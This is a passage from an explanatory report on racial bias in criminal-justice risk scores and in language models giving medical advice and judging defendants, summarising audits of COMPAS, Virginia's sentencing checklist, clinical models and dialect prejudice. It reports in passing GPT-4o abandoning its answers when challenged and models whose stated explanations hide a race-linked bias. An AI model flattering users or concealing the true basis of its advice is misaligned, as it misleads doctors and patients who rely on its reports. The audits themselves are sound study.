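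### Calibration or equal errors

People who put error rates first consider the position of a defendant who will not offend again. In Broward County, Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a higher-risk rating. To such a defendant, it matters little that the ratings were equally reliable on average, because a wrong rating can mean months in jail.

False positive rates can mislead because they depend on who else is in the group. Suppose police start making arrests for trivial offences, and 500 very low-risk people join the 1,000 in the first column of the table. The tool flags none of them, and none is arrested again. The false positive rate falls from 40% to 20%, although the same 200 people are still wrongly flagged.

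A tool can be perfectly calibrated without making good use of what is known about each person. For example, a tool that gave every member of the first group a 50% risk and every member of the second a 30% risk would be perfectly calibrated, because each figure matches the group's base rate. With a cut-off of 40%, it would flag everyone in the first group and nobody in the second.

Most checks of real tools have looked at how reliable the scores are. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a review of 11 studies of pretrial tools. The review found that the tools generally predicted about equally well across racial groups, though three of the studies found worse predictions for defendants of colour. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that comparing error rates might have led to a different conclusion.

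### Rearrest and reoffending

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute used new arrests to measure reoffending, but whether someone is arrested depends on the police as well as on the person. If 40% of each group reoffends, and police arrest three-quarters of the Black reoffenders and half of the White ones, the rearrest rates are 30% and 20%. A score that predicts rearrest accurately would then rate Black defendants as 50% riskier on average, even though the two groups reoffend equally often. The health algorithm that used cost as a stand-in for need had the same defect.

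There is good evidence of such a difference for drug offences. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) cites estimates that Black people make up 12.5% of illegal drug users and 29% of drug arrests. Black and White people use cannabis at similar rates, but police arrest Black people for possession about twice as often. The Council on Criminal Justice's *AI Taxonomy* (2026) warns that tools built on past arrests, charges and supervision violations tend to reproduce racial disparities.

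Defenders of the scores reply that arrests are a better guide to violent crime than to drug use, because victims often report violence, while police mostly find drug use by looking for it. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai respond by citing research that finds no racial difference in violent offending after adjusting for neighbourhood and economic conditions. That research addresses whether race itself explains crime, but it does not settle whether base rates differ, because a score predicts what will happen to people in the conditions they live in.

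Another response is to predict a different outcome. Virginia's checklist predicted a new felony conviction, which requires more evidence than an arrest, though every such case still begins with police or prosecutors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in outcomes that depend less on police activity, such as failure to appear in court. A tool that predicts missed court dates may be useful for bail decisions, but it is little help in deciding who should go to prison.

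Judges without a score also rely on arrest records, and may add their own biases. The evidence is mixed on whether decisions get worse when a court adopts a tool. In a 2018 simulation of bail decisions, Kleinberg and colleagues found that a machine-learning model could reduce jailing by up to 41.9%, or crime by up to 24.7%, while also narrowing racial disparities. A 2025 study by Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial checklist, would on their own have produced more false positives than the judges did.

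Biased arrests also undermine ProPublica's error rates, which rest on the same records as the calibration figures. For example, a White defendant with a high score who reoffends without getting caught counts as a false positive. Doubts about rearrest data are therefore a reason to distrust both measures and don't favour either side of the dispute.

### The cost of fairness

Some researchers accept that arrest data are flawed but argue that if developers make a tool fairer by forcing it to flag both groups at the same rate, it will give low-risk ratings to more people who go on to commit crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai think this problem is overstated, for two reasons. Several models can often predict an outcome about equally well, so developers may be able to find one that has a smaller racial gap and is just as accurate. And if arrests are a biased measure of crime, a model that becomes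 worse at predicting arrests has not necessarily become worse at predicting crime.

They tested this on the Broward County data. They trained a model to reproduce COMPAS's high-risk and low-risk labels, then produced versions that flagged Black people and everyone else at increasingly similar rates. Finally, they compared the original model and the version with the most similar rates against records of later arrests.

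| Type of error | Original model | Most equal version |
|---|---|---|
| Black people flagged, no new arrest | 63 | 2 |
| Other people flagged, no new arrest | 27 | 1 |
| Black people rated low risk, new arrest | 107 | 250 |
| Other people rated low risk, new arrest | 124 | 171 |

The article uses "false positive" for both kinds of error in different places, and the table follows the article's explanation of these results. Wrong flags almost disappeared, which suggests that the model achieved equality largely by flagging very few people of any race, but it missed 190 more people who had new arrests. Whether missing them did real harm depends on how many had committed crimes and how serious those crimes were. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai have shown that the usual estimates of this harm are unreliable, but not that the harm is small.

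They also report that COMPAS scores were 12% to 19% higher for Black people than for others with similar recorded characteristics. As far as outsiders know, the formula does not take race as an input, so this difference probably comes from inputs the comparison could not match. COMPAS labelled Black people high risk at 2.07 times the rate of others, and their ordinary model, which learned from COMPAS's labels, did so at 2.66 times the rate. This is evidence that imitating a skewed score can exaggerate the skew, but it does not show that COMPAS itself exaggerated the bias in arrest records.

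### Virginia's experiment with risk scores

Virginia is the best place to study how judges use a score because it introduced its checklist across most of the state on a single date and kept detailed records. The state had abolished parole in 1994 and lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds, it set a goal of keeping a quarter of nonviolent offenders out of jail and prison. From July 2002, defendants who scored low on the checklist had a box ticked on their papers that read "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". This meant probation or, for someone facing prison, possibly a shorter term in jail. Judges did not have to follow the recommendation.

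The 2019 version of Stevenson and Doleac's paper first compares defendants who scored just below the cut-off with those just above it, two groups alike in nearly everything except the recommendation. The recommendation clearly influenced judges. Defendants who received it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

They compared sentences before and after July 2002, using defendants who were not eligible for the checklist to account for other changes in the courts. The share of eligible defendants who went to jail or prison did not change, but judges had become more lenient with people who got the tick and harsher with those who did not. The version published in 2024 also reports no detectable fall in incarceration or gain in public safety.

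The racial gap in sentencing did not detectably change either. In the 2023 appendix, estimates for three periods favoured Black defendants, by 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points in the chance of incarceration, but none was statistically significant. The results in the 2019 version did not rule out sentences up to 12% longer for Black defendants relative to White defendants.

This null result is consistent with the checklist giving White defendants low-risk ratings more often, because a low-risk rating made only a modest difference. If the rating lowered everyone's chance of incarceration by 6 percentage points, as it did near the cut-off, an 11-point racial difference in ratings would widen the gap in incarceration by only about 0.7 points, which the study was too imprecise to detect.

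The racial gap did seem to grow where judges paid more attention to the score. Among the half of judges who responded most strongly to the tick, the incarceration rate for Black defendants rose by about 4 percentage points relative to White defendants, and their sentences rose by about 17%. Stevenson and Doleac describe this analysis as exploratory, and the 4-point figure is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

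### How judges departed from the recommendations

Judges gave an alternative punishment to 44% of the defendants recommended for one and 16% of those who were not. If judges depart from the tool more often for one group, they can create a racial gap even when the tool recommends alternatives at equal rates. Suppose a tool recommends alternatives for 40% of Black defendants and 40% of White defendants, and judges follow half of the recommendations for White defendants and two-fifths of those for Black defendants. Then 20% of White defendants and 16% of Black defendants get a recommended alternative, a gap of 4 percentage points.

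Stevenson and Doleac found no significant racial difference in how judges treated defendants with low scores. Among defendants with higher scores, for whom the checklist did not recommend an alternative, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to give one to Black defendants than to White defendants with similar scores and the same guideline sentence.

Yi-Jen Ho of Tulane University found the reverse pattern in more than 50,000 Virginia convictions for drug crimes, fraud and larceny. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, judges generally treated Black and White defendants equally harshly based on the score alone. But when the tool recommended an alternative to jail, judges refused it more often if the defendant was Black. Black defendants were 6% less likely to receive an alternative than similar White defendants, and their jail terms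 were a month longer on average.

In both studies, judges' departures from the tool's recommendations favoured White defendants. Ho describes judges denying Black defendants with low scores the leniency that the tool recommended, while Stevenson and Doleac describe judges giving White defendants with higher scores leniency that it did not recommend. The 2023 appendix reports that, among all defendants with a score, Black defendants received sentences about 27% longer than White defendants with the same score. The difference was still about 12% after adjustment for the guideline sentence, the judge and other characteristics.

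These differences do not prove that judges were biased. Two defendants with the same score can have committed offences of different seriousness, and a judge may know facts that are not on the checklist. Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, where prosecutors strongly influence the sentence.

The studies also differ on incarceration and reoffending. Ho found that a recommendation raised a low-risk defendant's chance of avoiding incarceration by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. This is consistent with Stevenson and Doleac's finding of no overall change, because Ho's figures leave out people who were treated more harshly without a recommendation. The findings on reoffending are harder to reconcile. Ho reports that about 14% of people reoffended when the judge followed a recommendation for an alternative, compared with 25.7% when the judge chose incarceration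 instead, and concludes that following the tool reduces crime. But judges may have incarcerated the people who were more dangerous. Stevenson and Doleac avoided this problem by comparing people on either side of the cut-off, and found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing.

Judges made some of the checklist's disparities worse, but they reduced the one between younger and older defendants. They were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to give alternatives to incarceration to defendants under 23 than to older defendants with the same scores, in keeping with a long tradition of leniency towards the young. In a simulation where judges always followed the checklist, incarceration of young defendants rose by 15 points relative to older ones, compared with an actual increase of 4 points.

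Judges would not reliably have closed the racial gap by strictly following the scores, either. In the 2023 simulations, releasing every low-risk defendant raised Black defendants' sentences by about 18% relative to White defendants', because White defendants had more of the low scores. When low-risk defendants facing prison got a year in jail instead, the racial difference was small and not significant. Larger sentence reductions for low scores give a greater advantage to the group with more low scores.

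### Judges elsewhere, and the law

Other courts show a similar pattern. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that Kentucky judges using a pretrial tool meant to reform bail ignored its recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar White defendants. This increased racial disparities in release. *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models* (2023) cites further studies in which judges who departed from a tool's recommendations mostly did so in favour of White defendants. In Pennsylvania, by contrast, staff who screened reports of child neglect reduced the racial gap in an algorithm's recommendations by allowing for its limitations.

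The most rigorous test so far is the first randomised trial of a risk score in real courts, which covered 1,891 cases. Judges saw the Public Safety Assessment in some cases and not in others, and they followed its recommendations 70% of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that seeing the score did not significantly change the judges' false positive or false negative rates for Black or White defendants. A trial of this size could miss small effects, particularly within one racial group. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also cite a 2024 review of 21 articles that found little evidence of racially unequal effects, but few of the studies were of high quality.

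One proposal is to design tools that account for how judges respond to recommendations. *Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) used 22,433 Virginia sentencing decisions by 206 judges to simulate a tool meant to stay fair whichever of its recommendations judges follow. The simulation assumed that judges would respond to the new tool as they had to the old one. A court would have to check that assumption in practice.

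The law lets judges depart from a risk score and seldom requires them to explain how they used it. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) discusses *Brooks v. Commonwealth*, a 2004 case in which a risk score had lengthened the sentence that Virginia's guidelines recommended. The state's Court of Appeals upheld the sentence as a proper use of the judge's discretion, without examining how much the judge had relied on the score. A section of the Code of Virginia, *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool*, in force in June 2026, requires a judge or other responsible official to make every decision about sentencing, probation and parole.

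Ho suggests that judges should pause and reconsider when they depart from a recommendation. Virginia's rules at the time of the studies did not encourage this. A judge had to give written reasons for a sentence outside the guidelines, but for a low-risk defendant both the ordinary sentence and the alternative counted as within them, so the judge could refuse the alternative without explaining why.

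## Medical advice from language models: how race changes it by task

Doctors can ask a language model how urgent a case is, which tests to order, what is wrong with the patient and how to treat it. The model reads the patient's race if it is recorded in the notes, whereas sentencing checklists and care management software leave race out of their inputs. Paired audits of all these tasks have found that the effect of race varies by task. Some models rate Black patients' cases as slightly more urgent, and some have proposed worse psychiatric treatment for them. For pain, which human doctors have long undertreated in Black patients, the most thorough audit found almost no racial difference.

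### Urgency, tests and admission

Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, had one language model write 500 emergency department cases. They made 24 versions of each, one with no social details and 23 that added a label such as Black, homeless or high-income. Nine other models then answered four questions about every version: whether the case was urgent, which tests to run, whether to admit the patient, and whether to order a mental health assessment. In April 2025 the team published a larger version in *Nature Medicine*, with 1,000 cases, 32 patient backgrounds and 1.7 million answers, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*

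In the 2024 data, the models rated Black, Native American, homeless and transgender patients as urgent more often than patients with no label, though by less than two percentage points for each group. They also recommended hospital admission more often for Black patients. Income affected the choice of tests more than race did. The models recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients and less often for low-income ones.

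The evidence for these racial differences is weak. If the models were unbiased, a difference as large as the one found would arise by chance about 2% of the time for urgency and 4% for admission. But Omar and colleagues compared 23 groups on four questions, and four or five of those 92 comparisons would probably pass the usual 5% test by chance. They also put each question to each model only once, so they could not see how much the answers would vary between runs. And they compared Black patients with patients of no stated race, so they did not measure the gap between Black and White patients.

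Other studies of emergency care have found little effect of race on its own. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) had seven models sort 2,280 cases into five levels of urgency. The cases came from real emergency department records, each rewritten in 12 versions to cover two sexes and six racial groups. The models treated men and women differently, and the difference was larger in some racial groups than in others. A test that averages men and women together could miss such a bias, because it might affect Black women but not Black men.

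Another emergency audit, by Jarrett and colleagues, used patients' actual outcomes to judge whether a change in priority did harm. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), by Young and Matthews, reports that in this audit a history of psychiatric illness, homelessness or drug use led to harmful changes, but race did not.

In May 2026, *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* used the Mount Sinai questions to test OpenEvidence, a medical model that bases its answers on published research. Tens of thousands of US doctors use it every day. In 100 emergency cases, its answers about urgency, tests and treatment were consistent across the 20 labels.

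A higher urgency rating helps someone whose illness is more serious than it looks, because treatment starts sooner. But someone with a minor illness may get tests and a hospital stay they don't need, and Omar and colleagues warn that this could deepen mistrust between Black patients and their doctors. Moving one patient up the queue also makes others wait longer. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that the *Nature Medicine* version compared the models' answers with those of physicians, which provides a partial standard for judging which ratings were right.

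### Mental health referrals

Patient labels changed mental health referrals far more than they changed urgency ratings, though race was seldom the main reason. In the 2024 data, the models recommended an assessment about 32% more often for gay, bisexual and transgender patients and 41% more often for homeless patients. Black patients did not have a significant increase across the nine models.

In some individual cases, however, the label "Black" alone changed the recommendations. In one, a 70-year-old had severe chest pain spreading to the back. At least five of the nine models recommended a mental health assessment when the patient was labelled Black but not when the case had no label, and two physicians saw no medical reason for the assessment. The label "heterosexual" had the same effect in this case, so some models may have been reacting to the mention of any personal characteristic.

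An unnecessary mental health referral can harm the patient. Severe chest pain that spreads to the back can mean a tear in the body's main artery, and a doctor who suspects a psychological cause may take longer to find it. The same referral could help a patient with undiagnosed depression, but nothing in these cases suggested depression.

Omar and colleagues asked GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, to justify 40 of these referrals. In 30 of them it cited the patient's group, typically on the grounds that doctors overlook mental illness in marginalised people. When the researchers challenged it, GPT-4o withdrew 20 of those 30 referrals and four of the other ten. The reversals are weak evidence that the referrals were wrong, because language models often abandon even correct answers when a user objects.

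*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern for stomach and bowel complaints. It tested ten models on 100 cases in 34 versions, asking about the type of bowel disease and whether the patient needed tests, an endoscopy or a referral for mental health care. Mental health referrals differed substantially and often between groups. The odds of a referral were 1.63 times as high for homeless Black patients as for patients with no label. If a model referred 10% of unlabelled patients, it would refer about 15% of homeless Black patients.

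Homeless patients of every race got more referrals, as did patients described only as poor or unemployed, so the result does not show that race caused the increase. Measuring a racial gap would require comparing homeless Black patients with homeless White patients.

Some evidence suggests that race matters in combination with other labels. OpenEvidence recommended mental health screening for 9% of unlabelled patients, 22% to 24% of transgender patients, 47% of Black transgender women and 78% to 87% of homeless patients. Kondrup and Imouza (2025) note in *Dr. Bias* that the *Nature Medicine* study also found more mental health referrals, more urgent ratings and more hospital admissions for Black transgender patients.

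OpenEvidence may have been more consistent about urgency, tests and treatment because doctors have detailed written rules for those decisions. Doctors rely more on judgement to decide whether someone with chest pain or a stomach bug also needs a mental health assessment, and that leaves more room for stereotypes.

### Psychiatric treatment

The clearest examples of worse advice for Black patients come from psychiatry. *Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025), a study led by Cedars-Sinai researchers and published in *npj Digital Medicine*, tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and NewMes-15, a medical version of Meta's Llama 3. The researchers wrote ten cases covering five diagnoses. Each case had one version that did not mention race, one that gave the patient a name associated with Black Americans, and one that used the name and stated that the patient was African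 American.

The models wrote a diagnosis and a treatment plan for each version, and two psychologists compared the answers across versions and scored them for bias. The diagnoses hardly changed, but the models often proposed worse treatment when the case stated or implied that the patient was Black. NewMes-15 showed the most bias and Gemini the least.

*Schizophrenia Diagnoses Have Highest Likelihood of AI Racial Bias, Study Shows* (Lutton, 2025) reports that language models showed more racial bias in schizophrenia cases than in cases of anxiety, depression, eating disorders or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). On a bias scale from 0 to 3, most of the models scored 2 or higher for their treatment of schizophrenia and anxiety, according to *Schizophrenia Diagnoses By Large Language Models Show Highest Likelihood Of Racial Bias*.

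TechTarget's *Racial bias evident in psychiatric recommendations by LLMs* gives examples from the other diagnoses. ChatGPT and NewMes-15 recommended medication for a patient with ADHD when the case did not mention race, but not when it said the patient was Black. Claude suggested guardianship for depression only when the case said the patient was Black. Gemini put more emphasis on cutting down alcohol in anxiety cases that said the patient was Black.

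Leaving out medication can deny a patient an effective treatment, and guardianship can take away their legal right to make decisions. The advice about alcohol is harder to judge because it could help a patient who drinks heavily. But the facts of the case were the same in every version, so there was no medical reason to stress it only for Black patients.

The psychologists scored 120 answers, only one for each combination of four models, ten cases and three versions, so ChatGPT might have left out the ADHD medication on some runs whatever the patient's race. The study also had no White patients for comparison, and its scores depend on the judgement of two people. It shows that these models could give seriously different advice about Black patients, but not how often they did so because of race.

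### Pain treatment

Doctors in the United States have undertreated pain in Black and other minority patients for decades. Young and Matthews cite an analysis of 20 years of American studies that found this disparity across many kinds of pain. Emergency doctors began prescribing more opioids after the late 1990s, but White patients remained more likely than others to receive them. In another study, half of the White medical students and trainee doctors sampled held false beliefs about how Black and White bodies differ, and those who did rated a Black patient's pain lower.

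A language model could learn the same bias from medical records and other text. In 2021 researchers published Q-Pain, a set of cases in which only the patient's race and gender change. They tested GPT-2 and GPT-3, early OpenAI models that predate modern post-training, and found significant differences in the treatment the models proposed. A later study gave 40 real cases to GPT-4 and Gemini and found that race did not influence their pain ratings or opioid recommendations.

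Young and Matthews extended these tests to many more models in November 2026. They began with four models that hospitals could run on their own computers and six cases of acute pain, such as a kidney stone and a broken thigh bone. In a trial run, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and the models copied it in 61% to 100% of their answers. Copied ratings cannot reveal bias, so the researchers replaced the patients' ratings with descriptions of behaviour, such as pacing the room or guarding a limb.

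The researchers then tested 17 models on the same six cases, and 14 of these also on the 50 main Q-Pain cases. Some models ran under several settings, such as with and without extended reasoning, which made 24 configurations. Each case appeared with Black, White, Hispanic and Asian patients of both sexes. Half of the tests stated the patient's race, and the other half gave only a name. They compared every other group with White men.

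This produced 1,386 comparisons. Before correction, 25 were statistically significant at the 5% level, but none were after the researchers corrected for the total number. A less strict correction, applied to only seven comparisons at a time, left the six significant differences in the table. All six favoured Black patients and came from Q-Pain cases that stated the patient's race.

| Model and setting | Patients | Difference from White men |
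|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning off | Black men | Pain rated 0.15 points higher |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | Black men | Pain rated 0.15 points higher |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | Black men | Opioid offered 10.3 percentage points more often |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, reasoning on | Black women | Opioid offered 10.0 percentage points more often |
| gpt-oss 120B, low reasoning effort | Black women | Pain rated 0.16 points higher |
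| Beam, reasoning on | Black women | Pain rated 0.17 points higher |

The differences in pain ratings are too small to matter to a patient. On the 0-to-10 scale, a change of about two points is clinically important, and the data from the Q-Pain cases ruled out differences of more than about a quarter of a point for every group and model.

DeepSeek shows larger differences in how often it offers opioids. With reasoning on, it offered one to White men 84% of the time and to Black patients about 94% of the time. The clinician who wrote the 50 Q-Pain cases thought a low opioid dose was right in all of them, so by that standard the extra offers helped Black patients.

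The results for opioid decisions were also less certain. The first part of the study used only six cases, so it could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in either direction. The Q-Pain results were more precise, and 229 of the 238 differences in how often a model offered an opioid were clearly smaller than 10 points. But many models offered opioids to nearly everyone, which suggests the cases were too clear-cut to reveal much bias. A model might still treat patients differently when the right decision is less obvious.

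The advice varied much more between models than between patients of different races. On the Q-Pain cases, Gemma 3 recommended the high dose for 6% of White men, while Llama 3.2 recommended it for 93%. The advice also depended on how a model was run. An online copy of Gemma 3 recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often than a compressed copy on the researchers' own computer. A hospital that switches models, or moves one to a different system, could therefore change its patients' treatment by more than any racial difference found in this study.

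The results cover short answers in a fixed format. The commercial models tested were small, cheap ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), and the companies' strongest models might behave differently.

### Diagnosis, referral and the wording of advice

Results for diagnosis are mixed. The 2025 review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* describes one study in which GPT-4 was equally accurate for patients of all races, and another in which it recommended fewer advanced scans for patients from underrepresented racial groups.

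The direction of bias varied by task in three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, tested the models on 19 cases and ran every version of each case 25 times. The versions varied the patient's ethnicity (Han majority or ethnic minority), sex, education, income and insurance.

| Task | Result | Group it favours |
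|---|---|---|
| Including the correct diagnosis among the top three | Differed by ethnicity in 7 of 19 cases, usually with fewer misses for minority patients | Usually minority patients |
| Referring the patient to another hospital | 1.1 percentage points more often for minority patients | Han patients, if referral means refusing care |
| Recommending an advanced scan | No significant difference | Neither |
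| Rating the patient's relationships with others | Rated as less healthy for minority patients | Han patients |

A referral can give a patient access to a specialist, or it can be a way of refusing to treat them. Liu and colleagues suspect refusal, because the models also referred uninsured patients 4.5 percentage points more often, and hospitals may want to avoid patients who cannot pay. That explanation fits the insurance difference better than the ethnic difference, which was small and inconsistent across the cases.

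The models also differed in the share of ethnic minority patients they invented. When they were asked to invent patients with high blood pressure, 20% of Qwen's patients belonged to ethnic minorities, as did 1.5% of Ernie's and none of Baichuan's, compared with 10% of real patients in China. Medical students who learned from these cases would overestimate the share of minority patients if they used Qwen and underestimate it if they used Ernie or Baichuan.

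Patients also ask chatbots for advice directly, and the wording of the answers may depend on who is asking. Kondrup and Imouza had an older, small model, Llama-3-8B, answer 42,000 medical questions from patients of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups. Its answers to Native American, Pacific Islander and Black patients were the longest and generally harder to read, while its answers to White and Asian patients were the easiest to read.

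Advice that is harder to read is a disadvantage for a worried patient, although a longer answer may also contain more information. The readability scores are suspect because they put the average answer to men and women above a school grade of 22, well past the end of a university degree. The formula may have treated long lists as single sentences, in which case part of the racial difference could come from formatting.

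### Suppressing race inside a model

Most audits look only at a model's answers. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, examined the internal activity of two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into thousands of features, each of which tends to become active when the model reads a particular kind of text.

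In one study, only 4.3% of the hospital discharge summaries stated the patient's race. In each model, the feature that best predicted race from a summary responded to phrases such as "African American". It also responded to conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy, and, more worryingly, to mentions of cocaine, prison and gunshot wounds.

To test whether this feature affected decisions, the researchers turned it up artificially and asked the models whether a patient was likely to become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Turning up features linked to White patients changed the share by 9 points at most. None of the models' explanations gave race as a reason, so a doctor reading them would not have noticed the bias. The models therefore associated being Black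 with violence, but the effect would be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers chose how far to turn the feature up.

They then tried switching the feature off. In the first test, the models invented patients with a given condition. The table shows the share of these patients who were Black.

| Condition | Ordinary model | Told to avoid stereotypes | Feature switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
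| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

Switching off the feature worked better than an instruction when the models invented patients, but it barely helped with decisions about existing cases. The researchers gave the models patient notes and Q-Pain cases that stated the patient's race. They asked whether the patients in the notes were at risk of the same three conditions and whether those in the Q-Pain cases should get pain medication. Switching off several race-related features at once changed the models' preference for "yes" over "no" by less than 3%. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the racial gap in four of the five tests. In the cocaine test it overcorrected, making the model more likely to suspect White patients.

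Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic notes, information about race may be spread across many features and mixed with medical information. If so, removing all the information about race could also remove facts that the model needs.

On the pain cases, the smaller of the two models favoured Black patients and the larger favoured White patients. If each model had a 50% chance of offering medication to a White patient, the chance for an otherwise identical Black patient would be about 54% with the smaller model and 45% with the larger one.

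Young and Matthews found no such difference when they tested the newer Gemma 3 on Q-Pain cases that stated the patient's race. The two findings are compatible because Ahsan and Wallace measured how strongly the models leaned towards each answer, which can reveal a bias too small to change the answer.

### Why the studies disagree

Young and Matthews think that post-training has removed the most direct forms of racial bias, at least from short, clearly worded tasks. This would explain why the early GPT models treated pain differently by race and most newer ones do not. But in 2026 OpenEvidence, a newer system, still referred some groups for mental health screening far more often than others.

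The effect of a model's age is hard to separate from the effect of the task. The 2024 emergency study reported that Llama 3.1 70B gave Black patients higher urgency ratings. In the pain study, its close successor, Llama 3.3 70B, offered opioids to every patient, regardless of race. The newer model may be less biased, or the pain cases may have been easier. To find out, researchers would have to test both models on both sets of cases.

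The form of the answer also varied. In the pain study, models answered with a number and a few fixed choices, while in the psychiatric study they could write a full treatment plan. A long plan has more places where a model could treat patients differently, and also more where random variation could look like bias.

Stating a patient's race may change the answer. All six differences that favoured Black patients in the pain study appeared when the prompt stated race, and Young and Matthews suggest that post-training may teach models to take special care when they see such a label. They did not test this, and the psychiatric study counts against it as a general rule, because some of the worst advice in that study appeared only when the case explicitly said that the patient was Black.

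The studies also used different comparisons. The pain study compared Black patients with White men, but the emergency and psychiatric studies compared Black patients with patients whose race was not mentioned. If a model gives more cautious advice whenever a patient's race is stated, the second method will show a difference for Black patients even if the model would give the same advice for patients labelled White.

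Nearly all of these audits used a single question with no earlier conversation. In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) asked four recent models to divide priority for treatment between two patients with similar chances of recovery. They then added one social detail, such as one patient's minority background, and asked again. In some runs the model could see its first answer, and in others it started a new conversation.

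In half of the 32 combinations of model and detail, the new detail had a significantly different effect when the model could see its first answer. In three of the four models, the detail often helped a patient when the model could see that answer and hurt the same patient when it couldn't, or the reverse. Race was among the three details with the largest effects when the model could see its first answer. A doctor who discusses a patient with a chatbot over several messages may therefore get advice that favours a different group from the one a single-question audit would predict.

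## Language models judging crimes: sentences, verdicts and charges

Researchers have also run paired audits of language models acting as jurors, judges or lawyers' assistants in criminal cases. In one experiment, the models were harsher on defendants who spoke as many Black Americans do. In another, they were harsher on White defendants. In a third, race made no detectable difference, but the model recommended prosecution in nearly every kind of case. The experiments differ in the crime, the cue to race and the model's role, and none of them determined what happened to a real person.

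### Convictions and death sentences by dialect

African American English (AAE) is a variety of English with its own consistent grammar, and many Black Americans speak it. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, tested whether using AAE changes a model's judgement of a speaker without any mention of race. They took 2,019 tweets in AAE, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation has "I am" in place of "I be". The researchers put each version into a prompt such as "A person who says this tends to be" and compared the probabilities the model gave to possible next words.

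The researchers then invented two trials in which a text by the defendant was the only evidence. In the first, the model chose between conviction and acquittal for an unspecified crime. In the second, the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the model chose between a life sentence and a death sentence.

| Outcome | Defendant uses AAE | Defendant uses standard English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
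| Conviction | 68.7% | 62.1% | Favours speakers of standard English by 6.6 points |
| Death sentence | 27.7% | 22.8% | Favours speakers of standard English by 4.9 points |

These figures are averages over models from GPT-2, released in 2019, to GPT-4. The conviction gap appeared in all four model families that could do the task. The death-sentence gap appeared in four of five, and one version of Google's T5 accounted for the exception. The averages also include a second set of tweets that were not translations of each other, so part of the gap could come from differences in topic. Hofmann and colleagues say the two sets gave similar results overall.

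Further tests suggested that neither a general bias against dialects nor one against nonstandard grammar could explain the result. Single features of AAE, such as "finna" for "about to" or a missing "is", were enough to bring out the stereotypes. Poor comprehension doesn't seem to be the cause either, because larger models understood AAE better than small ones but were more prejudiced against its speakers.

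The trials were very artificial. A tweet about a bad dream is not evidence of a crime, so a careful juror would acquit the defendant whichever dialect the tweet was written in. The experiment shows that the models associated AAE with guilt, but not how much that association would matter in a case with witnesses and forensic evidence, where the facts might outweigh it.

### What the models said about Black people

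When Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans by name, most of the models described them in complimentary terms. GPT-4's strongest associations were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". For people who wrote in African American English (AAE), they were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". The researchers compared the models' associations with the answers Americans gave in four surveys of racial stereotypes between 1933 and 2012. The associations with AAE speakers were more negative than the human answers in any of the surveys, and were closest to those from 1933.

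Post-training seems to have widened the contrast between the words models link to African Americans and those they link to speakers of African American English (AAE). GPT-3 was not trained on human feedback about its answers, but its successor, GPT-3.5, was. On a scale from −2 to +2, where 0 is neutral, the words linked to African Americans averaged −0.2 in GPT-3 and +1.0 in GPT-3.5. The words linked to AAE speakers averaged −1.1 in GPT-3 and −1.0 in GPT-3.5, a change that could easily be chance.

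Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback teaches models to conceal racism on the surface. A simpler explanation also fits the evidence. Developers know about open racism and train against it, but at the time they had no comparable measures against prejudice about dialect, as the researchers point out, so only the kind of answer that people were checking improved. The comparison rests on one pair of models, which may have differed in more than human feedback.

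All of these models are now old, but newer ones show the same prejudice. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) found that all 19 of the newer models it tested rated texts in AAE as less professional in tone. However, a lower rating for tone does not necessarily lead to a conviction.

### A sexual-assault trial

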